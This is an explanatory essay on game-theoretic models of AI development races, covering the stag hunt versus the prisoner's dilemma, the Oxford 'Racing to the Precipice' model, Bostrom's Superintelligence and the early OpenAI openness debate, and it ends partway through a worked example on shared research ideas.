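# How AI governance research came to describe relations between AI developers as an assurance game, 2014 to 2020

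## The stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and why the difference matters

In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each party does best by cooperating if the others cooperate and by defecting if they defect. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers at the University of Oxford, at OpenAI and in the effective altruism movement increasingly described relations between developers of advanced artificial intelligence as an assurance game. In their account, the developers would like to put safety first but hold back because they are unsure whether their rivals will do the same.

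The prisoner's dilemma offered a gloomier account, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. Either game can end in a race to the bottom on safety, with developers cutting their safety work in turn to avoid falling behind one another. An observer who saw only the cuts could not tell which game had produced them, but the two accounts differ on the cause and therefore on what would help.

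### Two developers and four outcomes

Suppose two labs are each building a powerful AI system. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate by working carefully or defect by working hastily. Careful work keeps investment in safety at an acceptable level, while hasty work cuts that investment to move faster. A lab gets *a* when both are careful, *b* when it alone is careful, *c* when it alone is hasty, and *d* when both are hasty. These payoffs include everything the lab cares about, which may include profit, prestige, the chance of an accident and the welfare of strangers.

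In the prisoner's dilemma, *c* is above *a* and *d* is above *b*. A lab does better by rushing whether its rival is careful or hasty, so it rushes whatever it expects the rival to do. In the assurance game, *d* is still above *b*, but *a* is above *c*, so a lab that expects a careful rival would rather be careful too. The usual full orders, from best to worst, are *c*, *a*, *d*, *b* for the prisoner's dilemma and *a*, *c*, *d*, *b* for the assurance game, and they differ only in their top two places.

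| Outcome for one lab | Payoff | Assurance game (example) | Prisoner's dilemma (example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | *a* | 3 | 3 |
| Careful alone | *b* | 0 | 0 |
| Hasty alone | *c* | 2 | 4 |
| Both hasty | *d* | 1 | 1 |

That one swap changes the number of equilibria. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both labs are hasty, while the assurance game also has a second, in which both are careful. Both labs would prefer the careful equilibrium to the hasty one, but a lab that switched from hasty to careful alone would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0.

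Both games assume that *d* is above *b*, which is a substantial assumption for AI. It holds if a lab would rather join a reckless race than be careful and lose. A lab that expected a reckless race to end in catastrophe for everyone, itself included, might well put *d* last. If its first choice were still to be hasty alone, the game would be Chicken. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the same change for states that fear war above all else. In Chicken, each side tries to convince the other that it will never back down, which is a different problem from a lack of trust.

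### The trust threshold

In an assurance game a lab's better choice depends on what it expects of its rival. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will be careful. Careful work is then worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* on average, and hasty work *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Careful work is worth more when

*p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*),

which rearranges to

*p* > (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)).

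The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the minimum probability that the rival will be careful for care to be the lab's better choice. A lab loses *d* − *b* by being careful when its rival is hasty, and gains *a* − *c* by being careful when its rival is careful too. The larger the possible loss relative to the possible gain, the more trust the lab needs.

With *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1), or one half. A lab that thinks its rival has a 60 per cent chance of being careful expects a payoff of 1.8 from being careful and 1.6 from rushing, so it is careful. At 40 per cent, it expects 1.2 from being careful and 1.4 from rushing, so it rushes, even though its values have not changed.

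If *c* rises to 4, careful work is worth 3*p* and hasty work is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Haste is better by exactly 1 at every level of trust, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. A lab will rush even if it is certain that its rival will be careful, because it gets 4 from haste and 3 from care. (The formula is undefined here because its denominator is zero.)

The careful outcome can also be very hard to reach in an assurance game. Suppose being careful alone means ruin, so *b* is −9, while *a*, *c* and *d* keep their original values of 3, 2 and 1. The threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Two labs will then both rush if each thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to be careful, even though both like the careful outcome best.

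The risk-dominant outcome of a game is the safer bet when each player is unsure what the other will do. The term comes from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who contrasted it with payoff dominance, the property of being better for everyone. In a symmetrical game like this one, the safer choice is the one with the higher expected payoff if the rival is equally likely to be careful or hasty. Mutual care is therefore risk-dominant when the threshold is below one half, and mutual haste is when it is above. The first set of numbers gives a tie. Lowering *b* from 0 to −1 raises the threshold to two thirds, which makes haste the safer bet even though both labs would still prefer that both be careful. Evidence that every lab prefers the careful outcome therefore doesn't prove that the labs will reach it.

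### Rousseau, Sen and Jervis

The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who used it in the eighteenth century to picture how early humans might first have worked together. To catch a deer, every hunter had to stay at his post. If a hare came within reach of one of them, he chased it and felt no guilt that his companions lost their dinner. Rousseau attributed this to a lack of foresight, since his hunters scarcely thought about the next day. Later writers added a fear that plays no part in Rousseau's version, that another hunter may leave first, and the argument about AI developers depends on that fear.

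The word "assurance" comes from the economics of saving. In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), the economist Amartya Sen considered how a society should weigh the future against the present. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) explains the two games he introduced for this purpose. The "isolation paradox" is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, where anyone who cooperates is likely to be alone in doing so. In the "assurance problem", cooperating is a player's best choice only if all the others cooperate, so everyone wants assurance that the others will.

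The requirement that all the others cooperate is hard to meet. Suppose again that the threshold is one half, and that a single hasty rival does as much damage to a careful lab as a whole field of them. A lab with one rival will be careful if it thinks that rival is more likely than not to be careful. For a lab with seven rivals, each independently 90 per cent likely to be careful, the chance that all seven are is only 48 per cent, so it rushes. On these assumptions, adding developers can end cooperation even if none of them becomes less trustworthy.

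Robert Jervis, a political scientist, applied the stag hunt to relations between states. He ranked disarming together as every state's first choice and being disarmed while others are armed as its last. He then asked why anyone would expect another person to sacrifice his own first choice. The other person might misunderstand the situation, give in to impulse when the rabbit runs past, or suspect that a third hunter will defect. Voicing that suspicion makes matters worse, because those who hear it have more reason to expect the speaker to defect, and so more reason to defect themselves.

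Jervis argues that states find it harder to cooperate than the hunters do, partly because governments cannot bind their successors and partly because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, which he and others call the security dilemma. A navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open was also large enough to threaten other countries' coasts. Planners may also overlook the cooperative outcome. Jervis reprints a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, which ranks the cases in which Britain builds, Russia builds or both build, but omits the case in which neither does.

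Jervis's list of what makes cooperation more likely corresponds closely to the payoff letters. Cooperation becomes more likely when *a* is higher, *b* is less painful, *c* or *d* is lower, or each side has a stronger expectation that the other will cooperate. OpenAI's policy researchers identified five similar factors for AI companies in 2019. Jervis gave most weight to *b*, the harm from being exploited. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does.

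### Reassurance or changed payoffs

If labs are in an assurance game, the useful measures are those that raise *p* or lower the threshold, which can be done without punishing anyone. Jervis recommended inspection for this case, where each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. He also recommended breaking a large transaction into small ones, so that each side can check at every step whether the other has kept its word, and loses little if it hasn't. A state may even gain by making its rival less vulnerable. Some American analysts argued around 1960 that both sides would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, since a rival that does not fear a first strike has less reason to launch one.

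In a prisoner's dilemma the same measures fail, because a lab that learns its rival will be careful can gain by exploiting it. The payoffs have to change. If a regulator in the example with *c* at 4 imposes a penalty worth 2 on a lab that is hasty while its rival is careful, *c* returns to 2 and the game becomes the assurance game with its threshold of one half, in which reassurance can help. If the penalty applies to haste in every case, *d* also drops from 1 to −1, and care becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A player may welcome such a rule because, as Jervis observed, each would give up its own power to defect if the others were under the same restraint. Indefinite repetition can have a similar effect without a regulator, because a player who defects now risks losing cooperation later.

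Hammond writes that anyone with the general good at heart should want to turn an isolation paradox into an assurance problem. He considers a "warm glow", a private satisfaction in having done one's part, as one way to do this. For AI developers, the equivalent would be lab staff valuing careful work for its own sake. Such motives matter only if they change the payoffs enough to outweigh the advantage of rushing, so a lab can care sincerely about safety and still have *c* above *a*.

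Mistaking either game for the other is harmful. A state that treats a frightened neighbour as an aggressor will arm against it and make the fear worse. Jervis cites British policy towards Hitler as an example of the opposite mistake. The policy would have suited a Germany with limited grievances, but with the Germany that existed, it "helped destroy Europe".

A state's statements of intent are weak evidence of what it wants. Jervis advised states to play down what they would gain by exploiting the other side and to stress what they would gain from cooperation, but a state that meant to cheat would follow the same advice. Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, built his theory around this difficulty. He defines trust as a belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*).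 Trust in this sense is a belief about the other side's preferences, and so about which game the other side is playing.

A rival with prisoner's dilemma preferences is always hasty, so *p*, the chance of meeting a careful rival, can be no higher than the chance that the rival has assurance preferences. If the threshold is one half and each lab thinks the other is only 40 per cent likely to have assurance preferences, both will rush, even if both in fact have them.

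Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, proposed overcoming mistrust through costly signals, gestures that an untrustworthy player would be unwilling to make. His central result is that two trustworthy players can reassure each other if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The gesture must be risky enough to be believable, but not so risky that a trustworthy player would refuse to make it. In later work, Kydd's leading case was Mikhail Gorbachev, whose often unilateral withdrawals from Europe in the late 1980s eventually reassured even suspicious observers in the West. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts, but this does not establish how often real players will manage to cooperate.

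In his later work, Kydd also warns against seeing rivals as friends who have misunderstood each other. In his model, two well-meaning states can spiral into hostility, but far more often at least one side in such a spiral has earned the suspicion. Whether AI developers are in an assurance game therefore depends on their actual preferences, and developers have an interest in saying that they are in one.

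### Who was writing about AI strategy in 2014

Few people were working on such questions in 2014, and many of them knew one another. The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005, studied large-scale risks to humanity, including advanced AI. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, had some of its main organisations in the same city. Its members discussed AI strategy on blogs and forums as well as in formal papers. DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014, was already trying to build general AI. OpenAI started in San Francisco in December 2015 and over the following years hired policy researchers, some of them from the Oxford institute.

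## The Oxford race model and Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2013 to 2016

In October 2013 the Future of Humanity Institute issued *Racing to the Precipice*, a short technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman on what might happen if several teams raced to build the first true AI. They assumed that this AI would be very powerful, so each team would want to finish first and might skimp on precautions to do so. Bostrom retold the model in his 2014 book, and the journal *AI and Society* published the paper in 2016. The game is not an assurance game, although Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman recommended building trust.

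### The rules of the race

Each team has a capability *c*, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' precautions don't affect the winner's chance of disaster.

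A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, a measure of how much worse a team finds a rival's safe success than its own. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out enmity above 1, at which teams would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

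Each team draws its capability at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, so when μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions. When μ is close to zero, the least careful team wins.

### Two teams that know each other's capabilities

The simplest case has two teams, each of which knows both capabilities. Call the difference between them the lead, and suppose the stronger team chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the trailing team must choose a safety level just below *s* − lead. Winning is then worth just under *s* − lead to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader succeeds times the value of a rival's success. The trailing team therefore gains by undercutting when

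*s* − lead > *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to

*s* > lead / *e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which it still wins, which is *s* = lead / *e*. If the lead is at least as large as *e*, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader settles on a safety level of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The leader cannot go higher because of what the trailing team could then do.

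| Leader's safety | Trailing team's payoff if it undercuts (just under) | Trailing team's payoff if it lets the leader win |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that real teams might reach such a point in small steps. If both start fully safe, the trailing team cuts its safety level to just under 0.8 and moves ahead. The leader cuts its own to get back in front, the trailing team cuts again, and so on until the leader is at 0.4 and its rival no longer wants to cut further.

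If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The trailing team then places no value on a rival's success, so it will accept almost any risk to prevent that success. If enmity were 0.2 or less, the leader could be completely safe with the same lead.

### Why trust alone does not make the leader safe

Even if the trailing team in the first example were certain that the leader would take every precaution, it would still undercut the leader on safety. It gets almost 0.8 by undercutting and 0.5 by being fully safe too. In an assurance game, that certainty would be enough to make it careful. The trailing team instead acts like a player in a prisoner's dilemma, who defects even when the other player is sure to cooperate.

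Both teams would nevertheless be better off if both were fully safe. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the trailing team 0.5 instead of 0.2. The leader would keep to such an arrangement because it would win anyway, but its rival would break it. The leader knows this, so it lowers its own safety.

Expectations matter a little. If the teams choose at the same time, the leader's safety level can end up anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on how far it expects the trailing team to cut safety. If the trailing team drops to 0.1, for example, the leader has to drop to 0.3 to stay ahead, and neither team then gains by changing its level alone. The paper's answer of 0.4 is the best of these equilibria. No amount of trust supports a safer one, so there is no level of trust above which both teams become careful.

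Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Reducing enmity changes the payoffs, which is the remedy for a prisoner's dilemma. They also mentioned agreements that would move the teams away from the equilibrium. Such an agreement would have to bind the trailing team, because a promise alone would not reduce that team's temptation to break it.

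### Enmity, numbers and information

"Racing to the Precipice" also solved the game for any number of teams and for two cases with less information. In one, each team knows only its own capability, and in the other, no team knows any capability, even its own. The paper described this last case as less odd than it sounds, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead to it.

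A team with no information about capabilities must choose its safety level *s* by comparing expected gains and losses. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε / μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But the team already has a 1 / *n* chance of winning, where *n* is the number of teams, and if it wins, the cut lowers its expected payoff by ε. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ / (*en*), or at total safety (*s* = 1) if that figure is above 1. More rivals and more enmity (*e*) therefore lower safety, while a wider spread of capabilities (μ) raises it.

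The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for a few sample races.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
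| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 18.7% |

Halving enmity in the two-team race with μ = 2 reduces the risk under full information from 41.7 to 22.9 per cent. Lower enmity never raises the risk in any version of the model, but adding teams usually does. The risk also rises as teams know more in every row of the table except the fourth.

"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities or their own. A team without this information chooses the same safety level whether the race is close or lopsided. A team that knows only its own capability can take extra risks when it is weak. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader has to take extra risks whenever its nearest rival is close behind. The paper treats this as an example of an information hazard, a harm that comes from true information. The result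 concerns only information about capabilities, and knowing what rivals intend might affect risk quite differently.

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, but the order of the other two cases can change. In the fourth row, where enmity and μ are both low, it is safer for every team to know all capabilities than for each to know only its own. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can also lower it. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The risk in the last two rows therefore falls from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent as the number of teams rises from two to five.

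Because of these exceptions, Armstrong and colleagues suggested sharing more information where capability matters little and enmity is low, and keeping more of it secret where capability matters a lot or enmity is high. But they also noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. They doubted that anyone could do much to change μ, which depends largely on the technology, beyond steering research towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks.

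All of this follows from the assumption that safety slows a team down. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, questioned that assumption in comments that Katja Grace included in her reading-group post *Superintelligence 28* (2015). He suggested that safety may help a team compete if consumers reward ethical companies, or if useful AI has to work closely with people over long periods. He also thought it plausible that many people in AI really cared about safety, given how many had signed a recent open letter about it. Signing a letter takes little effort, but Brundage had identified that the model assumes what developers want. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well, so it was mainly useful for probing assumptions and inspiring richer models.

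### What chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* added

Far more people encountered these ideas through Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) than through the technical report. The book is about machines that would greatly exceed human intelligence, and about the control problem, which is the task of making such machines do what people want. In chapter 14, Bostrom asks how much the world will cooperate in building them.

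Bostrom writes that a race dynamic exists when one project "fears being overtaken by another". A project with no competitors can therefore race if it does not know that it has none, and he thinks the Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly had they not wrongly believed that Germany was close to one. Mistaken fear of this kind also keeps hunters from cooperating in a stag hunt. Reassurance would remove the fear if the rival did not exist or did not want to race, but in the Oxford model the trailing team does want to race.

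A boxed passage in the chapter restates that model in words and two graphs. Bostrom describes a "risk ratchet", in which a team that is afraid of falling behind takes a little more risk and its competitors respond in kind. If the teams are equally capable, they end up spending nothing on safety. He adds that the race occurs when there is no deal between all the competitors, and that difficulties with bargaining or enforcement might prevent one. In her notes on the chapter, Grace compared the situation to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains from neglecting safety and does a little harm to everyone, except that here the winner takes all.

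Bostrom states the results with fewer qualifications than the paper does. He writes that more competitors mean more risk in every scenario and that each increase in information makes the race worse. The paper's formulas contradict the first claim even at full enmity. When teams know only their own capabilities and μ is 10, the end of the range that Bostrom plots, the risk is about 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. The second claim is false when enmity and μ are low. Grace also noticed that Bostrom describes precautions only as a penalty on performance, which would give nobody a reason to invest in safety, with or without a race. The paper avoids this problem by making safety valuable to the winner, who gets nothing from an AI that ends in disaster.

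Drawing on the formula's treatment of enmity, Bostrom recommends encouraging teams to invest in each other, since teams with a stake in each other's success will take fewer risks to win. His case for collaboration goes well beyond the model. He argues that it would reduce haste, leave more room for safety work, let projects share ideas about the control problem and make violence less likely. If two states were racing and one pulled ahead, the one behind might be tempted to attack, and the leader, expecting this, might be tempted to attack first.

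Bostrom also expected broad collaboration to spread the gains more widely. He argued that wide sharing would encourage collaboration, since people have less reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence if everyone benefits equally. Self-interest might favor sharing because the gains would be so large. The observable universe, if otherwise empty, contains more than one galaxy for each person alive, and most people would prefer one galaxy for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. Bostrom conceded that this argument fails for people who care about their rank, and for some moral views on which a billion galaxies are worth a billion times as much as one.

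In the race model's terms, a binding promise to share lowers *e*, because a rival's success becomes worth almost as much as one's own. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) later extended the model with such a commitment. Bostrom also thought that if outsiders could believe the promise, the project would attract more supporters and fewer enemies, because it would be known to be altruistic.

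For the present, the chapter proposed the common good principle, which holds that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. As Grace summarised the reasoning, starting early has the advantage that nobody yet knows who stands to gain most from cooperating. It is also hard, because few people yet regard the project as important, and they may agree to no more than a statement of principle.

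The common good principle raises the question of whether a rival is sincere. This question cannot arise in the 2013 model, because every team has the same enmity and knows that the others do. Among real developers who had all endorsed the principle, some might be sincere and others not. A sincere developer would then face the doubt about others that is central to the assurance game. Bostrom did not analyze this as a game, and he did not mention the stag hunt when he retold the race model.

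In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, his review of the book, Brundage agreed that collaboration was critically important but found little on how to bring it about. Bostrom had not explained how to get companies in a competitive market to invest in one another, or how to make scientific and engineering cultures more conscious of safety. Brundage thought the common good principle was worthy, but he was unsure how much progress it represented, since calls to build values into technology were not new.

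### Later models of safety and performance

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) later changed some of the model's simplest features. It models two rival states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period a state can wait until it understands the technology better, use a weaker and safer version, or use the most powerful version it can build. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. These are the 2013 payoffs with 1 subtracted from each, so enmity (*e*) means the same thing in both models.

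The models differ, however, on the effect of the lead. In the 2013 model with full information, a smaller lead is always more dangerous, until the lead is large enough for the leader to choose total safety. Stafford and colleagues found that this holds when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, because the laggard then waits until it has caught up before taking risks. A capable laggard that badly wants to win instead gambles on a technology it does not yet understand, since waiting would probably mean losing. It becomes more cautious once it has drawn level, because it can then get the same performance at less risk.

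An experiment offers some support for the idea that developers who fall behind become reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Participants who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and those who were ahead chose it less often. Participants were also more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so. These results come from exploratory analyses of a stylised game, so they are weak evidence about companies or states.

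Safety research can also have less effect than hoped because of risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk when an activity becomes safer. Stafford and colleagues give an example with enmity of 0.3. When each use of the most powerful version has a chance of disaster below about 17 per cent, both states always use it. Just above 17 per cent, an equilibrium appears in which the laggard holds back. If the states always settle on the safest available equilibrium, research that lowered the chance of disaster per use from just above this threshold to just below it would therefore make disaster more likely overall. If they were already using the most powerful version at every stage, the same improvement would make disaster less likely.

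A related model, which readers can explore in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022), supports a milder version of this conclusion. Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the app, explained that competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough as companies use it to build more powerful systems. The group considered a rise in total risk highly unlikely in practice. Where companies already build the most powerful systems they can, a safety improvement always reduces the risk, because they cannot use it to increase performance further.

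Later work also narrowed the finding that information increases danger. In the 2013 model, the smallest advantage in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for a small advantage that only slightly raises the chance of winning. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut safety sharply. Public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge except when small leads were highly decisive, as in the 2013 model.

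Two of the 2022 papers leave more room for cooperation than the 2013 model did. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact that can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the same starting position can have more than one equilibrium, and Stafford and colleagues analysed the one with the lowest risk of disaster. In their calculations, the best and worst equilibria differed most when the temptation to trade safety for performance was neither very weak nor very strong. In that middle range, each state avoids the riskier choice only if it expects the other to do the same, as in an assurance game.

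## The debate over open AI research, 2015 to 2017

In the Oxford race model, the gap between teams depends on luck and technology. A lab can also narrow the gap by publishing its research. OpenAI's founders promised to do this when they announced the organisation on 11 December 2015, which started an argument about whether sharing research makes a race safer or more dangerous. The answer depends partly on how many developers would be careful if they could count on the others to be careful too.

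### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI began as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. Its founding statement (OpenAI, 2015) said that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It also said that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. The original wording may have been more guarded, since MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), which appeared a day later, quoted the same sentence from OpenAI's website with the ending "as is possible safely".

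OpenAI's founders mainly feared that one company would control AI. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander quoted at length from the journalist Steven Levy's interview with Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-chairs. Musk thought that many AIs were probably better than a few. When Levy asked whether open research would help a villain, Altman answered that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones. He thought that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way, but that nothing could counteract a single, vastly more powerful AI that went wrong.

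### Alexander's careless rival

Alexander replied to OpenAI on 17 December with a parable. Some idealists in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise uranium, so they invent an atomic bomb that anyone can build from car parts. They post the instructions to every household, even though a mistake in building the bomb would destroy half the world.

Alexander then described AI development as a race between two characters. Dr. Good tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe, while Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about safety and wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because he skips years of testing. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him an unfair advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his discoveries, Dr. Amoral can use them at once, and the most careless person determines how fast AI is developed.

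Alexander stated the two conditions on which this argument depends. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which AI passes from modest to superhuman ability too fast for anyone to respond. The second is that powerful AI is difficult to control. He agreed that if progress were slow and control easy, the main question would be who controlled the AIs, and OpenAI's approach would make the most sense.

He thought the danger of concentrated power was much smaller than the danger of extinction. He noted that competitors had overtaken Microsoft and that governments could break up monopolies, and he thought even a world run by Google would be far better than human extinction. He argued that an AI could defeat the American military before the government noticed only if there were a hard takeoff, in which case publishing the research would also help someone who wanted to misuse it. He was somewhat reassured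 about governments because the United States had mostly failed to exploit its brief nuclear monopoly, though this is only one case.

Dr. Amoral is hasty whatever others do, so reassuring him would not slow him down. The end of Alexander's post is closer to an assurance game. After talking to people in the field, Alexander had the impression that competition was intensifying and that no Dr. Good could both keep up and stay careful. He had hoped that everyone involved would be "good cooperators", and OpenAI now looked to him like an act of desperation. Dr. Good would presumably be careful if his rivals were like him, but in Alexander's account they are teams led by various Dr. Amorals.

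### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

The founders discussed Alexander's post within weeks. On 2 January 2016, a sender whose name is redacted emailed Musk a link to the post and warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. The emails appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public through a lawsuit and by OpenAI.

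Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, accepted much of the argument. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in its name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was fine not to share the science. He still considered sharing everything the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange when Musk sued it, and Fortune (2024) reported it as a sign that Musk had agreed to limits on openness.

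The founders had considered such limits from the start. In June 2015, Altman proposed that they keep discussing which work to open-source. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Yet he told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. In March 2016, Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, drafted a more careful answer for a *Wired* fact-checker, conceding that OpenAI might hold back a dangerous technology. OpenAI included a similar warning in its public Charter in 2018.

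The emails also give some evidence of what the founders wanted. In May 2015 Altman wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In February 2016 Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news", because he believed the company wanted one mind to rule the world. In the race model this is high enmity, and guaranteeing that DeepMind would be careful would not have removed it. But Musk was writing about how much to pay recruits, and a few messages from two founders do not establish what the organisation would have done.

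### Two options that a close race removes

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) was the first full academic treatment of the question. The Future of Humanity Institute issued it as a technical report, and the journal *Global Policy* published it in 2017. Bostrom thanked DeepMind's three founders, among others, for comments. He used "openness" to mean promptly releasing all relevant source code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas, unless he specified otherwise.

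Bostrom expected the near-term effects of openness to be mostly good, since free software spreads useful technology quickly. He worried about the last stage before superintelligence. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them can work near the frontier and the leader's advantage shrinks. In the race model, this means a lower μ and more teams.

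A close race makes it hard for the leader to pause. Some of the work needed to control an AI may have to wait until the rest of the system exists, and Bostrom supposed that this work takes six months. A leader nine months ahead could do the work and still finish three months before its rival, but a leader two months ahead would finish four months behind unless the rival also stopped.

A close race also makes it hard for a developer to accept a slower system. Bostrom gave the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large advantage in technology or computing power could use the slower system for a while and look for a better method of control. It might also use the time to achieve enough global coordination to stop anyone from launching the faster, more dangerous AI. In a close race, a developer that alone uses the slower system may lose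 its lead at once.

A lab with a large enough lead can be careful and still win, so it does not have to trust the other labs. Openness about research removes that lead, and the outcome for each careful lab then depends on what the others do. In the payoff notation used earlier, openness lowers *b*, which raises the trust threshold. Openness can therefore make cooperation harder even among labs with assurance preferences.

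### How many rivals can hold back

Bostrom then argued that if enough developers have nearly the best technology, at least one will probably be willing to build superintelligence without adequate safeguards. That developer can undo the restraint of all the others, because if they wait, it will win.

If each of n rivals has a 0.9 probability of holding back, independently of the others, the probability that they all hold back is 0.9ⁿ.

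| Rivals | Chance that all hold back | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |

For ten rivals to be as safe as three, each would have to be about 97 per cent likely to hold back. This assumes that they decide independently, but developers who followed the same norm or reacted to the same evidence would tend to hold back or go ahead together. If they always acted alike, the chance that all of them held back would stay at 90 per cent however many there were.

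The figure of 0.9 may also change. A careful lab will rush if it has too many rivals, as in the earlier example of a lab with seven, and other labs that reason the same way will rush too. A modest chance that some developer is reckless can therefore lead careful developers to rush.

Openness adds rivals partly because it helps small teams. Bostrom illustrated this with a simple model in which building AI requires several key ideas and larger groups find each idea sooner. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding any given idea in the time available. Ten researchers working together then have a chance of about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If AI needs three ideas and everyone works in secret, the lone researcher has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding all three (0.1³) and the group has about a 28 per cent chance (0.65³). If two of the ideas are public, each needs to find only the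 third, and their chances rise to 10 and 65 per cent. The group is then about 6.5 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher, down from about 276 times.

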